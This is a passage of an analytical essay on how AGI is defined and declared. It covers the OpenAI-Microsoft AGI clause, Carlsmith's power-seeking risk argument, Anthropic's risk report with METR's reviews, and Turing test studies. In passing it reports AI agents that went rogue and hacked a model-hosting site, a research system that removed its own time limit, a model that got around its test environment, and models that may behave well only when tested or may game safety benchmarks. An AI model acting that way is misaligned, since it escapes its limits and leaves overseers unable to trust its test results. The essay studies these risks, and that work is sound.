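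A goal such as summarising medical records without inventing anything is easier to test than AGI, but dropping the word doesn't guarantee more precision. In autumn 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They left this goal about as vague as AGI. According to The Decoder, they would "define what that means" at that point and not try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI".

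### The AGI clause

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that nothing follows from a declaration of AGI, but at the time a great deal of money depended on one under OpenAI's agreement with its largest backer, Microsoft.

The arrangement dates from 2019. That July, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The contract became public years later as a trial exhibit. The 36-page document defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision at the time because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy.

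VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI's website in late 2023, the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI. Altman and Brockman were two of the six directors. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called it "unusual" for a board to rule on something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a possible "big dispute" because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

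The two companies had also agreed on a more concrete definition that year. In a December 2024 report that Willison quotes, The Information said that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder says this was added to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

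The Decoder thought the profit target could be many years away, because OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. But the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so a system might have qualified based on a forecast, before the money came in. The target makes sense as a contract term, because it protected Microsoft's return before its access ended, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. Three equally capable systems might all fail to qualify if the companies that built them competed until none made much profit.

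By 2025 the clause was causing conflict. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) said Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would declare this too early. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella called a company awarding itself an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, reported that OpenAI was considering an antitrust suit against Microsoft, its backer, during the prolonged negotiations.

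The companies then changed the terms twice. In October 2025 they added outside verification, according to OpenAI (2025), but left several rights and payments tied to AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that don't mention AGI.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
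| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a cap |
| Cloud services | OpenAI's API only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider |

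Under the October terms, OpenAI had a strong financial reason to want AGI verified early, because it would then have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft and been free to sell access to its models through other cloud companies. Microsoft had equally good reasons to want it verified late. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. The new terms came two months later. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and The Decoder reads the terms the same way. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the companies' public statements don't explain why they made the change or whether the panel still has a role.

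Brockman therefore seems to have been right when he told reporters in September that the term no longer had contractual consequences. His claim about Astra is less suspect in one respect, because OpenAI no longer stood to escape its payments to Microsoft by making it. The lack of consequences also made the claim easier to make. Six months earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to a panel of experts, with Microsoft watching closely.

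Some people also have an interest in dating AGI much earlier. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, citing GPT-4, alleged in a complaint published by HackerNoon that the company had already reached the threshold of AGI. An early date suited his case against OpenAI, which was that it had promised to develop AGI for humanity and not for profit. The complaint quoted Microsoft scientists, but their description of GPT-4 as an early and "still incomplete" version of AGI was weak support for the claim that AGI had arrived.

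### What Huang and Altman have said

Huang's September post was at least his third statement in 2026 that AGI had arrived in some sense. In March, according to TechSpot (2026), he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and imagined agents designing influencers and running online communities. He said an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, he described AGI as a senseless milestone that AI had already reached for certain tasks. He said what mattered was that AI was doing productive work and generating profitable tokens, and that the industry needed more computing power.

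"AGI for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction. TechSpot says that the March and September declarations both sound like attempts to sell more Nvidia chips.

Altman's remarks are harder to interpret. In February 2023, VentureBeat noted, an OpenAI blog post described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". That November Altman told Nadella on stage that he was excited to build AGI together, and told the Financial Times there was a long way to go. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term". A year later, shortly before the Astra launch, he called it an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance.

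This is partly consistent, because if intelligence is a continuum, it makes sense to use "AGI" for a general direction and care little about the exact point of arrival. But in August 2025 OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's access still depended on the term, so it was very useful to at least one party. By the time of the podcast, the companies had removed those conditions, and Altman had better grounds for calling the term irrelevant.

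Toby Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term but told Information Age that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve it to keep raising money. Information Age reported that investors valued the company at more than $852 billion and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. So even without the clause, OpenAI could gain from persuading people that AGI had arrived.

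### How reporters handled the claim

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* put Brockman's parting words in its headline. It didn't define AGI, quoted only Brockman and two of his colleagues, and didn't mention anyone's financial interest. But it warned that Astra had not yet been shown to do advanced real-world tasks without critical errors, and much of the article was about safety. Axios published the story while it was still developing, so there had been little time to find outside experts.

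Information Age published later and did much more to test the claim. It started with a loose definition, a system as intelligent as humans, and then had Rebecca Johnson examine two of OpenAI's definitions. Johnson asked why economic value should define general intelligence when it leaves out things like care and ethical judgment. The article also quoted the ARC Prize Foundation's disclaimer about Astra and mentioned OpenAI's fundraising and plans to sell shares.

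TechSpot focused on motive and was blunt about Nvidia's interest in selling chips, but it quoted no independent researcher. Its criterion for AGI also changed partway through, from doing "virtually anything" as well as a human to the much easier standard of performing "a broad range of intellectual tasks" that well. Forlini's launch report gave a stricter version of OpenAI's definition, covering *all* economically valuable work.

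The commentator Siegler thought Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become, and called this flippant. He put much of the blame on OpenAI, partly because of the Microsoft clause.

This sample is too small to judge the press as a whole, but the differences matter to readers. Someone who read only Axios could not have checked whether Brockman was right. A TechSpot reader would have known to be wary of Huang, but not what evidence would show whether he was right. One sentence stating the criterion and Astra's result on it would have helped more than a warning about motives.

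### Reasons to keep the word

A speaker's interest doesn't make a claim false. Huang would profit from sales of Nvidia chips whether or not Astra is AGI. If he would have made the same announcement in either case, it isn't evidence about Astra, and we should look at the test results instead. The ARC Prize Foundation ran its own tests, and Nvidia's revenue doesn't change how many moves Astra needed to finish a game. Aguilera Briones applies the same principle to definitions, arguing that a company with a stake in the verdict may write a sound definition but shouldn't also judge whether it has been met. Aguilera Briones also discloses that institutions adopting the paper's framework would be a professional benefit.

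Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers the argument from vagueness by comparing AGI to a region with vague borders that people are driving towards. The destination was clear enough to steer by from far away. The passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived when they are near the border, but that doesn't make the region unreal. The comparison explains how "AGI" could be useful in 2005, when no system came close, and so troublesome in 2026.

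Irving's description of a single region works less well if the five criteria describe five separate things that only seemed like one when they were all far off. AI met the loosest criterion in 2023, but three years later Astra still failed most freelance projects. If systems meet the remaining criteria within a few years, the single region will look like a good description, and people will probably stop caring about its exact border. If some of the gaps last for decades, separate names would be better.

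Todd draws a line at the human level, and there is a good economic reason to have one there, because the last few per cent of a job to be automated matter much more than the ones before. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person does the rest, that person can finish at most ten times as much work as before. If AI does 99%, the limit is a hundred times. If it does the whole job, the supply of human workers no longer limits output, and a company can expand by running more copies of the system.

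Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that other limits would remain, such as regulation, physical equipment and customers' willingness to change. Jobs would also reach the point of full replacement at different times, which would spread out the effect on the economy. Even so, an employer has good reason to care whether a system still needs a person working with it. That depends on the job and on how often the system fails, which an announcement of AGI doesn't specify.

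## The objection that checklists misstate arguments about danger

People who worry about catastrophe from AI also care about more specific facts than whether a system is AGI, such as whether it can do scientific research or break into computers. But in the public argument, people often treat the label as a substitute for those facts. Some reason that AGI has arrived and the world is still here, so the warnings were wrong. Others reason that AGI hasn't arrived, so there is nothing to worry about yet. Comparing these inferences with a full argument for danger shows what is wrong with both.

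### Six premises

The best-known careful version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI might permanently destroy humanity's potential by 2070. His premises are roughly these:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and are strategically aware.
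2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
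6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system with a goal its developers didn't intend could pursue it better with more money or computing power, and couldn't pursue it at all if someone switched it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread.

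He defines each of the three properties in the first premise. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at *some* set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It is strategically aware if that model lets it predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or stopped people from turning it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans but is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the board.

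Carlsmith says that none of this requires AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. His planner also doesn't need several features that critics find missing in current systems. It doesn't have to learn after its training ends or have objectives before someone gives it a task. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage would therefore not disqualify the model.

In 2021 Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the 2021 figures imply that the last five together had a probability of about 8% (0.05 / 0.65). Learning only that the first premise was true would therefore have raised his estimate from 5% to 8%. Most of his doubt was about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

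### "AGI is here, and nothing terrible has happened"

Jensen Huang has come closest to making this inference in public. At the All-In Summit in September 2026, the host asked whether we had reached AGI, and Huang said he thought we had, according to *黄仁勋发声* (龙). At the same event he listed predictions that he said had failed, including that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would soon write 90% of code, and that GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". About a week after the summit, he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026).

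Huang didn't present these remarks as a single argument. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, notes that he calls safety "paramount" and compares AI to cars, which became safer as they improved. Huang disagrees with Carlsmith's third premise because he expects ordinary engineering to keep AI under control. This disagreement would be just as relevant if nobody had declared that AGI had arrived.

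The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan makes a milder version of the inference. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, Sloan (2026) dates AGI to OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper and proposes that everyone acknowledge that it has arrived. He says that doing so "tears away the veil of any-minute-now millenarianism" and reveals an ordinary deployed technology. He is thinking mainly of companies that keep promising utopia in return for more money and electricity, but acknowledging AGI would also weaken warnings of disaster.

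But Sloan is using the loosest criterion for AGI. GPT-3 would attempt almost any written task, but it didn't outperform the best humans at anything that brings power. Carlsmith wouldn't have expected a catastrophe from it, so six years without one don't count against any of his six premises. Huang's standard at the summit was even further from Carlsmith's. He said that a self-driving car doesn't have to make him an omelette and is already superintelligent in its narrow field. But driving well gives a car no power over people, and Carlsmith doubts that self-driving cars have any strategic awareness.

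Even if current systems satisfy the first premise, a few months without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that they are safe. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views, that such systems bring a 10% chance of catastrophe each year and that they bring none. After one year without a catastrophe, that person's confidence that the systems are dangerous should drop from 50% to 47%. After ten such years, it should be 26%. A long period of safety would be decent evidence, but we haven't had one yet.

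Huang's list of failed predictions is a fair reason to distrust the people who made them. Some writers who take the danger very seriously accept part of the list. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, agreed that Anthropic's chief executive had been wrong to predict that AI would write 90% of code within months. But forecasts about jobs and code depend heavily on how fast companies adopt a technology, and have little to do with whether a capable system would seek power. The warning about GPT-2 was more relevant, although it was mainly about people misusing the model.

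Some incidents have also already happened. Hong mentions reports of rogue agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including a case in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The damage was far less than $1 trillion, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the companies took the incidents seriously enough to slow some of their training.

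Todd had warned months earlier that declaring AGI too soon is "rhetorically deflationary", because people will ask why things aren't crazier if AGI is such a big deal. He expects an AI that can do almost everything a human can to behave less like a tool and more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. That could lead to explosive economic growth or to humans losing power. He thinks the public won't be ready for this if it has already heard that AGI is here and life goes on.

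Sloan's essay supports Todd on this point, since one of its stated purposes is to deflate expectations. But a declaration could also have the opposite effect. OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution within days of Brockman's announcement, and some listeners may well have found the two messages more alarming together. Neither Todd nor Sloan offers evidence about how audiences react. The effect of calling a system AGI is also not evidence of whether it is AGI, and Todd relies on published definitions to judge that.

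### "It isn't AGI, so there is no danger"

In 2025, after many people found GPT-5 disappointing, White House official Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His claim was about timing, and he didn't say that AI posed no danger. But Mowshowitz complained that people were using such claims to justify policy that assumed AGI was decades away. He compared Krishnan to someone who heard in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war was growing, then dismissed the warning in 1911 as a fantasy.

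The comparison shows that a quiet interval doesn't refute a warning about the following years. But Mowshowitz picked a case that he knew had ended in war, so it doesn't show that the warning about AI is a good one. Still, Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, so one disappointing model in 2025 hardly affects his first premise and has no bearing on the others.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, had offered a much fuller argument that current AIs aren't dangerous because they aren't AGI. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) replied to researchers who had become more optimistic after studying language models and finding no sign of hidden plotting. Ruthenis accepted their findings but thought they were about the wrong kind of system. The classic arguments for danger start from humans, who can model the world, deceive each other and pursue goals over many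 years. They apply to artificial systems that can do the same. If language models can't, they aren't AGI, and studying them reveals almost nothing about it. Ruthenis compared this to studying gorillas' brains to learn how to win a philosophy debate with a human.

On this view, "arbitrarily-big LLMs should be totally safe" as far as extinction is concerned, because the missing abilities limit what they can achieve and how much harm they can do. But companies want to remove the limit on ability, and Ruthenis feared that an engineer would do it with a small design change while still believing that language models are safe.

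A commenter replied that an AI no smarter than a person could still transform research if it were cheap and ran a hundred times faster. The commenter saw about a 15% chance that AI would automate research while being unable to scheme without writing out its reasoning where people could read it, and thought most of the classic worries wouldn't apply in that case. The commenter added that careful experiments on current models could provide useful data about later ones. Ruthenis conceded that "nearly no data" in the title might not have been the most accurate wording, but stood by the main point that AGI may not share the limits of today's models.

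In a September 2025 comment on Mowshowitz's post, Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI, but gave a probability of about 20% to a group of scenarios in which they transform the world or cause human extinction. Ruthenis reasoned that they might approximate general intelligence well enough to automate AI research, which could produce a model capable of killing everyone. Ruthenis agreed that policy should be largely the same whether or not such a system is "really" intelligent. In a separate post, Ruthenis found it plausible that current methods would lead to somewhat general AI researchers, but not superhuman ones.

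Gary Marcus doubts the catastrophe without making this inference. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026) responds to a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who said on television that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus doesn't think that AI is superintelligent yet or that machines are trying to take over. But his main objection is that even a superintelligent AI with a motive would need some way to kill everyone, and he has never seen a good explanation of how it would do so. This objection applies to the last steps of the argument and doesn't depend on what we call current systems. It is less of a problem for Carlsmith than for writers who predict extinction, because people could permanently lose power without dying out.

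### Two invented systems

A hypothetical system called Specialist gets full marks in seven of the ten domains in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, but none for long-term memory storage, vision or hearing. Its total is 70%, so it isn't AGI by their definition. However, it designs, runs and interprets AI experiments better than the best human researchers, and keeps its notes in files.

Specialist probably satisfies Carlsmith's first premise. AI research is a kind of science that brings power, a long research project takes planning, and a system trained on most of the internet can represent what it means for a company to shut a model down. Its lack of sight, hearing and memory might not last long, because it could help design a successor that has them. This would take time, because Specialist would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

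None of this by itself makes Specialist dangerous, since it might have exactly the goals its developers wanted. Carlsmith says he has never heard of a threshold of ability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he deliberately set his own low enough to include some systems that aren't very threatening. But Specialist's score of 70% is no reason to stop worrying, because it lost points for being deaf, which has almost nothing to do with the risk.

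A hypothetical system called Generalist does every mental task only about as well as an ordinary adult. It has no gaps, so it is AGI by a reasonable version of the full-profile criterion. A single copy does not outperform the best humans at anything, so it fails Carlsmith's test of advanced capability and poses little risk of taking over.

A company could run a million copies of Generalist, though, and Carlsmith allows an advanced system to consist of many smaller ones working together. A million ordinary adults probably couldn't prove a theorem that had defeated the best mathematicians. But if each copy made a hundred phone calls a day, they could speak to 100 million people in a day, which no human persuader can do. Whether Generalist is dangerous depends partly on how much computing power it can get, which an ability profile doesn't measure.

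### Yudkowsky on the Riemann proof

In November 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, made an argument about a real system that resembles the case of Specialist. An Anthropic mathematician had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. In a response quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky expects that the methods behind the proof can make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks unfortunately includes making better AI.

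He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium isn't immediately deadly, but people should worry about what the same production line could do next. The comparison is more worrying than it sounds, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 15%. Physicists can calculate how much work is left, but nobody can calculate how far proving theorems is from automating AI research.

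Yudkowsky also thinks this result differs from earlier ones because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. When AI solved other famous problems, a sceptic could say that those problems happened to be easy for machines. Choosing the problem beforehand mostly rules out that explanation. A week before the announcement, forecasters still didn't expect a solution until about 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their forecasts.

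This argument depends on whether AI research is enough like mathematics, not on whether Claude is AGI. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with near certainty, so a system can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones worked. Some AI research is similar, because researchers can measure whether a change to the training process improves a model's predictions. But a single experiment can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and nobody has a definite test for which experiments are worth running.

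There is a little evidence that AI models have been weak at this kind of judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June (METR 2026). On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR still judged it roughly in line with the existing trend of improvement, and five months is a long time in this field, so the finding is only a weak reason to doubt Yudkowsky.

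If he is right that AI improves fastest at whatever people can test conclusively, it could get better at building powerful systems much sooner than it gets better at making them safe. Safety is hard to test because, according to Cotra, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a safety benchmark may only have learned to game it.

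### Can anyone test the warnings?

People who warn about AI are partly to blame for the confusion over AGI. In a footnote, Carlsmith lists several things that writers have meant by the term, including human-level AI, a human-like ability to learn, and a particular way of building systems. He adds that it sometimes just means "the big AI thing; *real* AI; the special sauce". Even he used a Metaculus forecast of 2038 for the first AGI as evidence about when the systems he was discussing, which he defined differently, might arrive. After years of hearing forecasts of AGI alongside warnings of disaster, the public could reasonably expect disaster to follow AGI.

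A more serious charge is that some writers have made danger part of the definition of AGI. In 2023 Ruthenis wrote that anyone who pictures an AI incapable of careful, hidden plotting is "not imagining an AGI". By that definition, a system that turns out to be unable to plot isn't AGI, so its harmlessness can't count against the claim that AGI will be dangerous.

Ruthenis also made a testable prediction that language models would not make "stellar scientific discoveries" on their own. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this, even allowing for human help. Ruthenis could reply that developers have changed how they train the models since 2023, so the prediction no longer covers them. But the promise that language models are safe also depended on training staying the same, so it would no longer apply either.

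Vague warning signs are also a problem. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to its users, act in ways its creators didn't want, and edit its own code or break out of its testing environment. By 2024 AI had done all of these. An AI research system from the company Sakana had removed its own time limit, and OpenAI's o1 model had got around a badly configured test environment to reach a file. Yet each case looked dull once examined. The Sakana system, for example, was built to fix errors and treated running out of time as another error.

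Alexander worries that nothing will ever seem scary once a real AI has done it. A risk writer can use his examples to argue that the predictions came true and everyone ignored it, while a sceptic can argue that the predicted behaviour arrived without the predicted danger, so it was never a good sign of danger. They could only have settled this if someone had said beforehand how serious an incident had to be to count, and what would follow from it.

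The sceptics' claims are no easier to test. If the world is still here in 2030, Huang's 0% will look right, but a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of disaster would also have expected the world to survive. A disaster that proved Huang wrong would leave nobody to observe it. Scribner notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10–20%, acknowledges that such estimates are a "wild guess". Cotra similarly complains that AI companies rarely state their safety claims in a form that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

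Carlsmith's argument is easier to test than most, because each premise can be checked separately. He chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers would live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. In the table below, the $1 trillion figure and the date are his, and the other tests are suggestions.

| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible | A system runs a months-long research project better than leading specialists | Systems are still failing at such projects decades from now |
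| 2. Strong incentives | Companies give planning agents wide access to money, code and networks | Companies mostly choose narrower tools |
| 3. Hard to make safe | Agents that passed safety tests seek unintended power when they get a real chance | Several generations of capable agents get such chances and don't take them |
| 4. Great damage | Unintended power-seeking causes more than $1 trillion of damage | Nothing close to this has happened by 2070 |
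| 5. Permanent loss of power | People struggle to regain control after smaller incidents | People contain every incident quickly, even as systems improve |

The sixth premise is missing because it is mostly a judgment about values, which no observation could settle. The fifth is the hardest to test, since the only conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Tests of the third could mislead, because a system that wanted power might behave well while it knew that people were testing it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with more specific claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim now, and if it is true, good behaviour in safety tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

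Some forecasts give a date, such as Todd's estimate in early 2026 of about a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029. If it doesn't happen by then, that alone won't show he was wrong, because he thought it unlikely. But if someone publishes many such forecasts, readers can check whether about a quarter of the events rated at 25% happened.

### Assessments without the word

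Todd would prefer people to stop saying "AGI" and use more precise terms. He recommends the milestones from AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario:

- An **automated coder** can replace the whole software engineering staff of a leading AI project.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** can fully automate AI research and development.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is better than the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
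- A **top-human-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.
- An **artificial superintelligence** is better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

These milestones separate the two invented systems well. Specialist has reached at least the second without coming near the fourth, while Generalist has reached none. But "twice the gap" is ambiguous. If the best researcher finishes a project in 10 weeks and the median researcher in 20, the gap is 10 weeks, and no system could beat the best researcher by 20 weeks. If we instead treat the gap as a factor of two, the system has to be four times as fast as the best researcher and finish in two and a half weeks.

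Todd also likes Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI", which is defined by AI's effect on society, because it includes systems that are brilliant at science but bad at most jobs. However, the definition doesn't help identify which systems will have that effect. Carlsmith avoided the term for a similar reason. An AI that took power from all of humanity would be transformative, but that is the outcome he wanted to predict, so he needed to describe the system that would cause it.

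AI companies set danger thresholds for specific abilities. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, and that rating would matter just as much if Astra couldn't remember a conversation or follow a film. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had changed both since its previous report, which shows that a company can change its danger thresholds too, though Anthropic does list the changes.

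Anthropic argues in the report that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers didn't intend. The argument resembles Carlsmith's in reverse. Anthropic claims that the models probably don't have strong abilities they could use covertly, that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of it. Each claim, if true, blocks a different step towards disaster, and none mentions AGI.

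METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions.

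The second inference is partly right, because the limits of current systems are the main reason for thinking them safe. But the limits that matter are in abilities such as running long research projects or acting without being noticed, and a model could overcome those while still scoring badly for hearing or memory. The case for thinking models safe also gets weaker as they become more capable, unless safeguards and training improve too.

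In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In June, METR had thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it had too few hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities from its tests alone.

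Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the November verdict. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

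## Which humans, which system and how much help

Even if Anthropic published everything it showed METR, people could still draw opposite conclusions, depending on which humans they compared a system with, what they counted as part of the system, and how much human help they allowed. People rarely state these choices, but each can change the verdict under any of the main criteria for AGI.

### One person, an expert or a team

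Suppose a test covers ten fields and an ordinary adult scores 40 out of 100 in each. A specialist scores 95 in one field and 40 in the other nine, for an average of 45.5. An AI system that scores 80 in every field has a much higher average than either person. But it scores lower than each specialist in that specialist's own field, and lower in every field than a team of ten specialists, one per field. The system is therefore far above human level or well below it, depending on which humans it is compared with.

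Writers on AGI use all of these groups. DeepMind's levels rank a system among skilled adults, ARC Prize uses the median of the people who completed a level, and four of Marcus and Brundage's tasks are at the limit of what anyone can do. Chen and colleagues insist on comparing systems with individuals. Erika Johnson reports that they blame industry leaders for setting stricter standards based on profitability.

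Individuals are the right comparison for a claim that a system has the kind of general intelligence people have, but it is easy to compare the system with a team without noticing. A critic who complains that a model writes worse than a novelist, argues worse than a barrister and plans worse than a general is comparing it with three people, none of whom could do the other two jobs. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by comparing the model with a beginner in each field.

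Testers could avoid both mistakes by giving the same people every task, with the same time and tools as the AI, and reporting what share of those people the AI matches overall. Employers could use separate results that compare the AI with practitioners in each field. Comparing the AI with everyone's combined skills is a better test of superintelligence than of AGI.

Some researchers would rather drop the human comparison. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that calls for evaluators to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. Dropping the comparison may well produce better evaluations, but it can't settle whether a system is AGI while the usual definitions mention human level.

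### Passing for human in a short chat

The Turing test, proposed in 1950, compares a machine with individual people. Jones and Bergen ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge chatted with the person and the machine side by side for up to five minutes. A typical conversation contained only eight messages in total.

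Some of the models had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others had only instructions to convince the judge they were human and some background about the game and recent news. In a later experiment, 205 people judged 15-minute conversations. The percentages show how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
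|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

A perfect imitation would score 50%, so GPT-4.5 with a persona seemed more human to the judges than the real people did. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person does. They suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

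A persona can also lower the standard by changing which human the judge has in mind. In 2014, organisers at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test. It had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges might forgive its odd English. The organisers relied on Turing's remark that judges would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not a pass mark.

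The judges also asked few questions that test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but they rarely tried either. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that linguistic features of the answers alone predicted judges' choices between people and GPT-4 or GPT-5 better than chance.

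Judges who decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something tended to be right, so a model with wide knowledge has to withhold some of it to pass. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness", which describes these results fairly. They show that a model can pass for a stranger in a casual chat with an untrained judge. That matters a great deal for fraud, but it is weak evidence that the model can reason, learn or hold a job.

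### Harder Turing tests

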